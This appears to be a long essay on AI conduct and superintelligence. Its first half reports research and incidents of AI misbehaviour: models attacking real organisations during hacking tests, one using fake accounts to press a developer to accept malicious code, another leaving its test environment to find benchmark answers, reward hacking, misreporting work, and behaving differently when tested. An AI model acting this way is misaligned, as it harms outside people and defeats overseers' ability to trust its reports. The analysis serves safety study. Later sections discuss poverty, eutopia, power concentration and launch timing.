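GPT-4o wrote each question to target a particular band. The researchers checked the questions by having GPT-5.1 estimate the bands without seeing the targets. Its estimates matched both ends of the band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. For psychopathy, only 26 of 420 matched exactly. The agreement between the two models shows that the questions are fairly consistent with the written definitions, but nobody knows the true bands. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to score any AI system. When someone does, a model that understands people well may pick the cooperative answer without being cooperative, much as a job applicant can on a personality test.

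### Changing conduct more than ability

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained several language models on one narrow task, writing code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model built for programming. It did not appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational.

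The educational version is the most informative comparison. Both groups of models practised writing flawed code, so learning to write it can't explain why only one group misbehaved elsewhere. A likelier explanation is the purpose that the examples implied. A programmer who quietly puts security flaws in a customer's software is behaving badly, unlike one who writes the same code for a lesson. Separate tests would be needed to establish that the extra training left the models' other abilities intact.

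In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code and had the resulting misaligned model write sequences of numbers. They removed every answer containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. This could make the second model misaligned too. Lists of numbers can hardly teach a model how to do harm, so the training probably changed its conduct and not its skill.

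Anthropic separated willingness from skill more directly in September 2026. It gave models a simulated hacking exercise that they could finish only by attacking an outside company, which the instructions said would not count. Anthropic made the attack simple so that a model's choice would depend on its willingness rather than its ability. Eight of Anthropic's ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.8, never attacked. A variant of an Opus model attacked in 38% of runs after Anthropic had trained it to be more willing to "reward hack", which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. The true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%.

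Instructions alone can have an even larger effect. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) used 76 written scenarios that invite a model to do things useful for almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself. He ended each scenario with a short passage telling the model either to put finishing its task first and protect its ability to act, or to be open and accept human control. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed the behaviour.

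He tested two sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each size came in a base version trained only to predict text, an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions, and a "thinking" version trained to reason at length.

| Model | Encouraged | Discouraged | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
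| 4B instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| 4B thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| 30B base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
| 30B instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| 30B thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

In the larger instruct model, the behaviour fell from about four answers in five to one in 35. Part of the drop came from refusals, which rose from 12.68% to 19.72% of its answers. Hoscilowicz did not test ability separately, but he changed only the text the model received and not its parameters, so the model kept whatever it had learned to do.

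The larger instruct and thinking models also misbehaved less than the smaller ones when discouraged, which Hoscilowicz takes as a sign that more capable models are not necessarily harder to control. The evidence for this is weak, because with so few scenarios, the gap between 4.23% and 2.82% amounts to about one answer. He warns against reading much into differences this small.

A model that swings from 82% to 3% has no firm tendency to seek power or avoid it, at least in this test. Its behavior depends on whoever writes the end of its instructions. That is reassuring if the writer means well, but Hoscilowicz notes that the same responsiveness lets a malicious user steer the model towards harm, especially if its maker has published its parameters for anyone to download.

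### Removing an ability

A company that can't choose who uses its model may prefer to reduce what the model can do for them. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) connects the decision with fears that more autonomous AI would make hacking far easier.

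Moonshot noticed that its model got better at exploiting security flaws as training went on. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material scattered through the general training data and to security tasks in the later training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the resulting model against a version trained with the security material and tasks left in, using recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A model passed a task if it took control of the program within three attempts.

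Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% of the tasks without the cuts to its hacking skills, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the previous model, Kimi K3, a score of 33.3%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain over Kimi K3. Much of the skill evidently comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could not have removed without ruining the product.

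These figures come from Moonshot's own test, which outsiders cannot repeat. The comparison is still unusually useful because the company reports results for the same model with and without the change. A model that lacks a skill, unlike one trained to refuse, cannot use it however a request is worded. This also means that defenders looking for flaws in old software lose some help.

We can't infer the model's motives from the cuts. Kimi K3 was far worse at exploiting flaws than its successor, but Constantin reports that it drew scrutiny in August after leaving its test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. A model's skill at hacking doesn't determine whether it is inclined to break rules.

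### Claude in real systems

Anthropic examined motive more closely in its assessment of four incidents. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. Each test gave a Claude model a fictional target and a piece of secret information to retrieve. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

| Model | What it did |
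|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program in a public software library and used a password exposed by one of the 15 systems that installed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target |
| An internal research model | Broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abandon its task |

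The mistake gave the models an opportunity that the testers had not intended. The models already had the ability, which the tests were measuring, so the remaining question was whether they would use it against strangers.

In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' accounts of their beliefs.

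It had several reasons for the change. The researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and those copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged this for about 1% of the pieces. The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with added hints that the internet was real. At one point in the run, the hints raised the share of replays in which the model admitted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before.

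Plainer statements did work. When Mythos 5 was told outright that the system was live on the public internet, it never continued publishing the program the way it had started to, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder to touch only the systems named in its task made the model stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps since.

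Anthropic describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. The models were trying to follow the testers' instructions and gave too little weight to the people outside the exercise. Earlier writers used chess robots and paperclip makers to show that an AI can cause harm without hatred, and this is a mild, real example. Unlike the paperclip maker, which would not care, Mythos 5 usually stopped when someone told it clearly that it was hurting real systems.

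The research model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped attacking on its own. But when Anthropic replayed its run, it carried on attacking most of the time, so the original stop was weak evidence that it had a better character than Mythos 5.

Anthropic also built simulations to compare its models under similar conditions. In one, the hacking exercise had no permitted solution. In another, a model doing ordinary technical work could finish only by going beyond the limits of its test environment.

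| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 behaved by far the worst in the first test, but Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse than Mythos 5 in the second. How a model behaves in one setting is therefore an imperfect guide to how it will behave in another. The absolute rates of bad behaviour are also likely to be higher than in ordinary use, because another AI was adjusting the hacking exercise to elicit it.

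Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has commissioned an independent investigation from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute had meanwhile seen similar conduct in a test where it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

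### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model could carry out more complex tasks with less human help. At the end of September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

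Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, identified two tests on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes them as tests of whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and whether it reported what it had done. These weaknesses make each other worse, because a user can correct an assistant that admits exceeding its instructions but may never find out if it gives a false account.

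The tests measured tendencies, but the same tendency can have several causes, and the scores Jain described cannot show which one is responsible. A model might misreport its work because its training rewarded reports that sounded successful, or because it had learned to hide actions that people would stop. The second cause would be far more alarming than the first, which would call for better marking of the model's work.

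However, they were enough for OpenAI's decision, because a company can decline to sell an assistant that misleads its users without knowing why it does so. The case is also evidence against assuming that conduct improves with ability, since the model needed more supervision even though OpenAI had designed it to need less.

### What the tests can miss

A model that fails a test of ability might pass under other conditions. Moonshot gave its models a hint and three attempts at each task, and a different hint or further attempts might have produced more successes. NIST describes its results for Kimi K3 as preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks. Testers also have to think of an ability before they can look for it, which is harder when much of the skill comes from general training data, as with Kimi's hacking.

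Tests of conduct can miss rare behaviour. A model that did serious harm in one of every 10,000 tasks would have a 98.5% chance of doing none in 150 test runs. If customers then gave it a million similar tasks, it would do serious harm about 100 times. Searching a very large number of records can find rare events, but only after they have happened. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as severe as the four it already knew about.

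Testers can also choose the wrong situations to test. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its conduct as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In the later hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier checks missed the problem. It had never run a test using a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real.

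Test results are also hard to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, because the suspicion could change its conduct in either direction. It might behave better to make a good impression, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they had written, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. So the 31% and 33% in the table may exaggerate what they would do to real people. But the models' own statements are weak evidence of what they believe, as the original incident showed. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute still disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognize when they are being tested.

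All these problems would probably get worse with a superintelligence. It would be better at recognising tests, and it could have abilities that no human tester had thought to look for. It would also face choices that today's models do not. For example, no current model has a real chance of taking control of a country, so nobody can observe how one would behave if it did. A mild habit such as ignoring inconvenient evidence might do far more damage in a system that powerful, though better training might remove the habit before anyone builds one.

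The record so far makes it hard to forecast how later models will behave. Anthropic scored its models' biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Most of its older models averaged between about 4.5 and 6. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, followed by Mythos 5 at about 4 and Mythos 5.1 at about 1.6. Anthropic thinks changes in its training explain much of the recent improvement, but it does not know why Mythos 5 did so much worse than the models just before and after it.

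## Would people who control a superintelligence use it well?

If a superintelligence reliably does what its controllers ask, whether it ends poverty or cures diseases depends on what those people want and on the institutions they work through. People can already solve some of the problems they hope a superintelligence would solve, so their record on those problems is some guide to what they would do with a more powerful tool.

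### Problems people can already afford to solve

*End of extreme poverty* (Kharas, Faye and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 800 million people lived in extreme poverty in 2025. The most direct remedy would be to give them money. According to the latest version of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, $170 billion a year would cut the poverty rate from 12% to 1% in 23 countries that are home to half of the world's poor. Worldwide, it would cost about $330 billion a year, or 0.3% of global income. An earlier draft of the paper (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) notes that people spend seven times as much on alcoholic drinks. It also finds that using the World Bank's newer poverty line of $3 a day, instead of $2.15, raises the cost by about half.

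Preventing most child deaths would also be cheap by world standards. In 2024, 4.9 million children died before the age of five (WHO, *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die*, 2026). Proven, low-cost measures such as vaccines and skilled care at birth could have prevented most of these deaths. According to estimates in a Gates Foundation report covered by Fortune (2025), good primary care costs under $100 per person a year and can prevent up to 90% of child deaths. Sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia, where 83% of the deaths occur, have roughly 3.3 billion people. Even if none of them had any care now, providing it would cost at most $330 billion a year, or another 0.3% of world income.

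Part of the difficulty is logistical. Governments don't know exactly who is poor, because household surveys typically reach between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Officials have to guess from things they can check, such as what a house is made of, so they pay some people too much and miss others. In the 23 countries, this guesswork makes reducing the shortfall 5.5 times as expensive as it would be with perfect information. Large payments from abroad could also push up exchange rates, and Kharas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this on a national scale. War adds to these difficulties, and children in fragile and conflict-affected countries are nearly three times as likely as others to die before they are five.

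Logistics can't explain why the money is missing, because the estimate of 0.3% already allows for the guesswork. Delivering the payments would cost extra, but UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, calculates that rich countries could cover that too if they kept their promise to give 0.7% of national income. In 2023 that would have been $425 billion, and they gave about half as much. UNICEF's *The Child Survival Dividend* reports that aid then fell by 23.1% in 2025, to $174 billion, in a year when the world spent $2.9 trillion on its armed forces. UNICEF blames the continuing deaths on "inattention, political drift and misalignment", not malice. Governments have a motive to help, but it is weak, and each would rather that others paid.

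The record also includes great successes. Annual deaths of children under five have halved since 2000, which UNICEF credits to deliberate investment. The number of people in extreme poverty fell by 1.1 billion between 1990 and 2015, mostly because poor countries' economies grew. A superintelligence could speed up growth, and it could make aid much cheaper by working out who needs it, so that people's limited generosity would achieve more. But its controllers would still have to ask it to do these things, and people have left some problems partly unsolved for decades even though solving them would be cheap.

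### How a wonderful future could fall short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that ending poverty and disease might still leave most of the possible good undone. They define a eutopia as a future at least 90% as good as the best that humanity could feasibly reach, and a "mostly-great" future as one at least half as good. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* explains that they compare futures using gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a 50% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is as good as getting the other for certain.

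Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a "common-sense utopia" could have a serious flaw that its inhabitants never notice. In this test case, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature flourishes, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

Digital minds are one possible source of such a flaw. If people own them as they own software today, an enormous number of beings might have much worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds get the vote instead, they could soon outnumber humans and replace human values with their own. A society might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. It might fill the future with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, or insist on friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters. If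 more happy lives make the world better, a hundred billion people might be far too few. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which answers are right, and they think that often no option is safe on every reasonable view.

History suggests that people can have moral flaws they don't notice. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishment, often without seeing that these practices were wrong. Today, farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions, and most people accept it.

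Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a low score on any one of them ruins the total:

value = factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor 10

| Scores on ten factors | Value if the factors average out | Value if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| All 80% | 80% | 11% |
| All 90% | 90% | 35% |
| All 95% | 95% | 60% |
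| All 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 10% |

A society that scored 80% on every factor would have lost almost nine-tenths of the possible value, even though it would seem to have done well. It would need about 99% on each factor to reach a eutopia.

Multiplication is plausible for some goods. Someone with a loving family, money and interesting work may still have a bad life because of severe depression. But nobody knows how many factors there are, and a longer list gives a lower total. The factors may also rise and fall together, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right. Suppose there is an even chance of a wise society that scores 100% on all ten factors and a foolish one that scores 60% on all of them. The average score on each factor is still 80%, but the expected value is about 50%, not the 11% that comes from multiplying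 the averages.

### Survival and flourishing

If humanity's future would probably fall far short of the best even if it survives, improving that future could matter more than making survival more likely. In an example with numbers close to his own views, MacAskill assumes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe such as extinction or an AI takeover, and that its future would on average be 10% as good as the best if it does.

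- Making survival certain would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%. The gain is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best possible value.
- Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 percentage points of value in the 80% of cases where humanity survives. The gain is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

The second gain is 36 times as large as the first. On these figures, raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

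The factor of 36 depends heavily on the assumption that surviving futures are on average 10% as good as the best. If they were half as good, the factor would be 4. If they were 90% as good, it would be about 0.4, and survival would be the bigger problem. MacAskill put the value of a surviving future below 1% in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, and later settled on 5 to 10%. The factor also leaves out how much anyone can achieve. MacAskill thinks improving the far future is probably harder than reducing the risk of extinction, so he ranks the two as roughly equal priorities.

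### Are abundance and freedom enough?

Many people would say the common-sense utopia is about as good as a future needs to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this view "easygoing liberalism". It holds that what matters is that people can live as they choose, so wealth and freedom are more or less enough. If this view is right, nobody would have to agree on what the best future is, and the people who control a superintelligence could use it well by making everyone rich and leaving them alone.

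People who used a superintelligence to pursue their own happiness might also produce a very happy world. Economic history supports this idea. Hardly anyone who got rich was trying to enrich the whole world, yet the world is far richer than it was a few centuries ago, because trade usually benefits both sides. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that self-interest gives nobody a reason to create happy people who would otherwise never exist, and that it might give people a reason to create digital servants with bad lives.

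They also argue that it is surprisingly hard to find a moral theory that rates the common-sense utopia close to the best possible future. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a utopia in one solar system is worth almost nothing compared with one that fills 20 billion galaxies. A theory that puts a ceiling on value can rate the small utopia highly. But if it counts goods and harms separately, a tiny fraction of harm in a universe full of settlements can add up to enough to pull the total far below the best possible. Subtracting harms from goods before applying the ceiling avoids this problem but creates another. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out the good elsewhere, adding one happy solar system would turn a worthless future into a mostly-great one.

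These are real difficulties, but a theory with no ceiling on value can lead to fanaticism. It implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. In their example, someone divides their confidence equally between three theories. The common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two of them and 0.0001 on the third, which has no ceiling. The average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find other ways of combining the theories more plausible, and these give more weight to the theory without a ceiling.

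Even if they are right, a future can fall far short of the best without being bad. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best may sound barren when it could be today's world with all the harm and pain removed. That would be an immense improvement for anyone now living in poverty. The easygoing view is therefore convincing about what would be very good for people now alive, but less convincing as a claim that nothing much better is possible.

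### Will people aim at the best?

A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to make them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill say they think it unlikely that most people with power would work out what makes a future good and then want to bring it about.

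People with very different outlooks agree on a lot today, but mainly on things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and money. Once everyone had plenty of both, they would have to decide what to use them for, and they might disagree. For example, a mind designed for the greatest possible pleasure might have hardly any wishes, which would horrify someone who thinks a good life consists of fulfilling one's wishes.

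Past moral progress is also weak evidence that people who control a superintelligence would use it well. Much of that progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do that, and engineers could design digital workers who never complain.

A superintelligent adviser could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which probably cause many moral disagreements. But people tend to pick advisers who share their outlook, and may not want to follow an argument to a conclusion they dislike. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner would probably still buy it even if they suspected that, after a thousand years of ethical reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead.

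Wealth might make people more generous, because a person who has everything they want has little reason to keep the rest, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Giving is a larger share of what billionaires spend, perhaps 20 to 50%, because they reinvest most of their income. Still, some wants may never be satisfied, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

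There are also philosophical reasons to doubt that people who control a superintelligence would use it well. Moral truths, if they exist, may be so strange that people who learn them don't care to act on them. If there are no moral truths, people who start with different values have no obvious reason to converge on the same ones, however long they reflect. This argument is strongest if only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as the best one. If the range is wide, rough agreement would be enough to reach one of them.

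### Trade and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in a minority who do aim for the best future, perhaps as few as one person in a million, because they could trade with everyone else. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a small group wanted as many happy lives as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Similarly, if most people were indifferent to digital minds, those who cared could pay them to treat digital minds well. A superintelligence could help by finding such deals and making contracts that nobody could break.

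Trade works best when people want different things. Two groups that both want every galaxy for incompatible purposes have little to offer each other. They might find a compromise, such as creating beings who are both blissful and wise, but one group's best use of a galaxy may be nearly worthless to the other. The timing of a bargain could also matter, because people who are still poor by future standards might be satisfied with a modest share, while people who already have everything else may want a share that grows without limit.

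People who can bargain can also threaten each other. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat a vast number of animals unless Bob hands over his resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, he has less to spend on anything good. People with good aims may be especially vulnerable to threats, because they care more about preventing cruelty and are less willing to use it themselves.

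Threats could do great damage even if people carried out only a few of them. Suppose carrying them out used up 1% of all resources, and everyone else used the other 99% as well as possible. If a unit of harm cancels a unit of good, the future is worth 99 − 1, or 98% of the best. If harm counts 100 times as much, as some people think extreme suffering should, the future has a negative value, 99 − 100, or −1% of the best.

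Laws against extortion help today, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system could define extortion clearly enough to prevent every destructive threat. They say they have not studied the problem deeply. Little public research exists, partly because people who study threats worry about giving others ideas for them. So nobody can say with confidence whether the good from trade would outweigh the harm from threats.

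### If a few people keep the power

Trade between many groups is possible only if many groups have something to trade. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, points out in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that power is already unequal. The three richest men own about $1 trillion between them, while nearly six billion people cannot vote in a free and fair election. But power is still fairly spread out, since no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%.

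Advanced AI could change this even if it always obeyed people. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* borrows the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the chance of carrying out one's will despite resistance. People can resist a ruler today partly because the ruler needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's summary of her argument, describes how automation could make human labour less valuable while giving small groups huge AI workforces. One company might also pull far ahead of its competitors if its AI rapidly improved itself. A LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration* warns that this could produce states more stable and more totalitarian than any before them. An obedient superintelligence would make this easier because it would carry out orders that human soldiers sometimes refuse, such as firing on a crowd.

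Power could become concentrated without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar stressed that most people could also lose power gradually. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports that Amodei, who is among those gaining power, is uneasy about how suddenly and accidentally power in the AI industry has become concentrated.

MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a world dictator would probably work out what was best and do it. Their doubts about whether people in general would do so apply just as much to a dictator, and concentrating power also reduces the chance that someone with good aims will be there to bargain with the rest. Suppose 1% of people would use their power to bring about the best future they could. If a thousand people chosen at random shared control of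 a superintelligence, the group would almost certainly include at least one such person, who could bargain with the others. If only ten people shared it, the chance would be about 10%. The real odds might be worse, because people who end up with great power are not chosen at random, and many will have sought it. A single ruler would at least have no rivals to exchange threats with, but everyone else would depend entirely on that person's character.

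Bad rule has usually ended partly because rulers die and cannot fully control their successors. MacAskill warns in another of the essays, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, that advanced technology could remove both limits. Medicine that helps patients live much longer could also prolong a dictator's life, and an AI could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death.

Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, so that no single office has an overwhelming advantage. A parliament with an AI as capable as the president's, for example, would have a better chance of discovering an attempt to evade its control. She also wants AI tools that help people understand what is going on. But these arrangements have to exist before a small group gains control, because people who no longer need anyone else's work or consent would have little reason to accept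 them.

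## Does the size of the possible good justify building one soon?

A superintelligence that cured diseases this year would save people who will die if it arrives later, and each second of delay in settling the stars loses trillions of possible lives. Bostrom considered the second loss in 2003 and still concluded that anyone who counts all future lives should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. Such a delay would lose only a small fraction of the future, whereas a catastrophe could lose all of it.

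Bostrom estimated that lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the usable future lasts a billion years, for example, waiting ten million years loses 1% of it, the same as the expected loss from an extra percentage point of risk. A one-year delay loses only a billionth, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

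The case for waiting is weaker if a nuclear war or an engineered disease might destroy humanity during the delay, when a superintelligence could have prevented it. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 0.1% a year, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about a tenth of a percentage point to make up for it. That is a million times the earlier figure, but still a modest reduction to expect if safety research makes much difference.

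People who care only about those already alive face a harder choice, because most people alive today will die long before ten million years have passed. Bostrom noted in 2003 that they would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the benefits arrive, and he did that calculation in 2026.

### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will do so before long anyway. Likewise, about 170,000 people already die every day. He rejects the view that building a superintelligence is like playing Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing.

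His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He assumes that without one, people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the difference between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If one is launched, he assumes medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that chance never rose, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

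Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Since 40 is 2.9% of 1,400, the inequality holds whenever the chance of survival is above 2.9%. It would therefore hold even if the risk of killing everyone were 97%.

The 97% threshold depends on how much longer people would live. If a superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%. The 97% figure also assumes that people value a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Suppose they instead value each year 3% less than the one before. By Bostrom's formulas, their present prospects are then worth about 18 years and the longer lives about 33, so the same gain in life expectancy gives a threshold of 44% instead of 97%.

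### How long to wait

Launching now and never launching are not the only options, since people could wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom models this by supposing that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at a constant rate. The delay that gives existing people the longest life expectancy is:

best delay = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln [*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

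Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If safety work removes a share *g* of the risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these results:

| Risk of launching today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
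|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | No delay | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting a long time to build a superintelligence makes sense only when the risk is high and progress on safety is neither very fast nor very slow. A few years are enough when progress is very fast, and when it is very slow, people die during the wait and safety barely improves.

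Bostrom then varies his assumptions about what people care about. The effects are easiest to see in a single case, where the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year.

| What people care about | Best delay | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 15.3 years | 23% |
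| The same, and life after a successful launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| The same again, with a typical aversion to risk | About 9 years | 31% |

Discounting lengthens the best wait before launch because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries. The prospect of better lives shortens the wait because people want the improvement to begin sooner. But with the same discounting and safety progress, immediate launch is never best when the risk is above about 52%, however good life would become. Aversion to risk also matters, because few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom's typical setting for this aversion, taken from studies in health economics, implies that a person would want about a 60% chance of winning before taking that bet.

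His constant death rate overstates the harm of short delays. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The model therefore roughly triples the deaths in the first years of a delay, although the true rate would eventually exceed 2.5% as the people now alive grew old.

Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Ordinary causes kill that many people in about 470 days. So even if a superintelligence would stop all those deaths at once, delaying it by roughly 470 days would be justified if the delay lowered the risk by one point. If all future lives count, a delay of more than ten million years could be justified for the same reduction.

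The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, because researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help them. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps another year of fast progress before it slows. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

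The best plan would also respond to evidence. Bostrom models tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its chance of killing everyone. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so such tests can expose a terrible system but can hardly tell these two apart. They would be even less useful if the system could tell it was being tested.

People who agreed about the risk would still disagree about the best date. With a 50% risk and 5% yearly progress, the first formula gives no delay for someone with ten years left to live and a delay of almost 15 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

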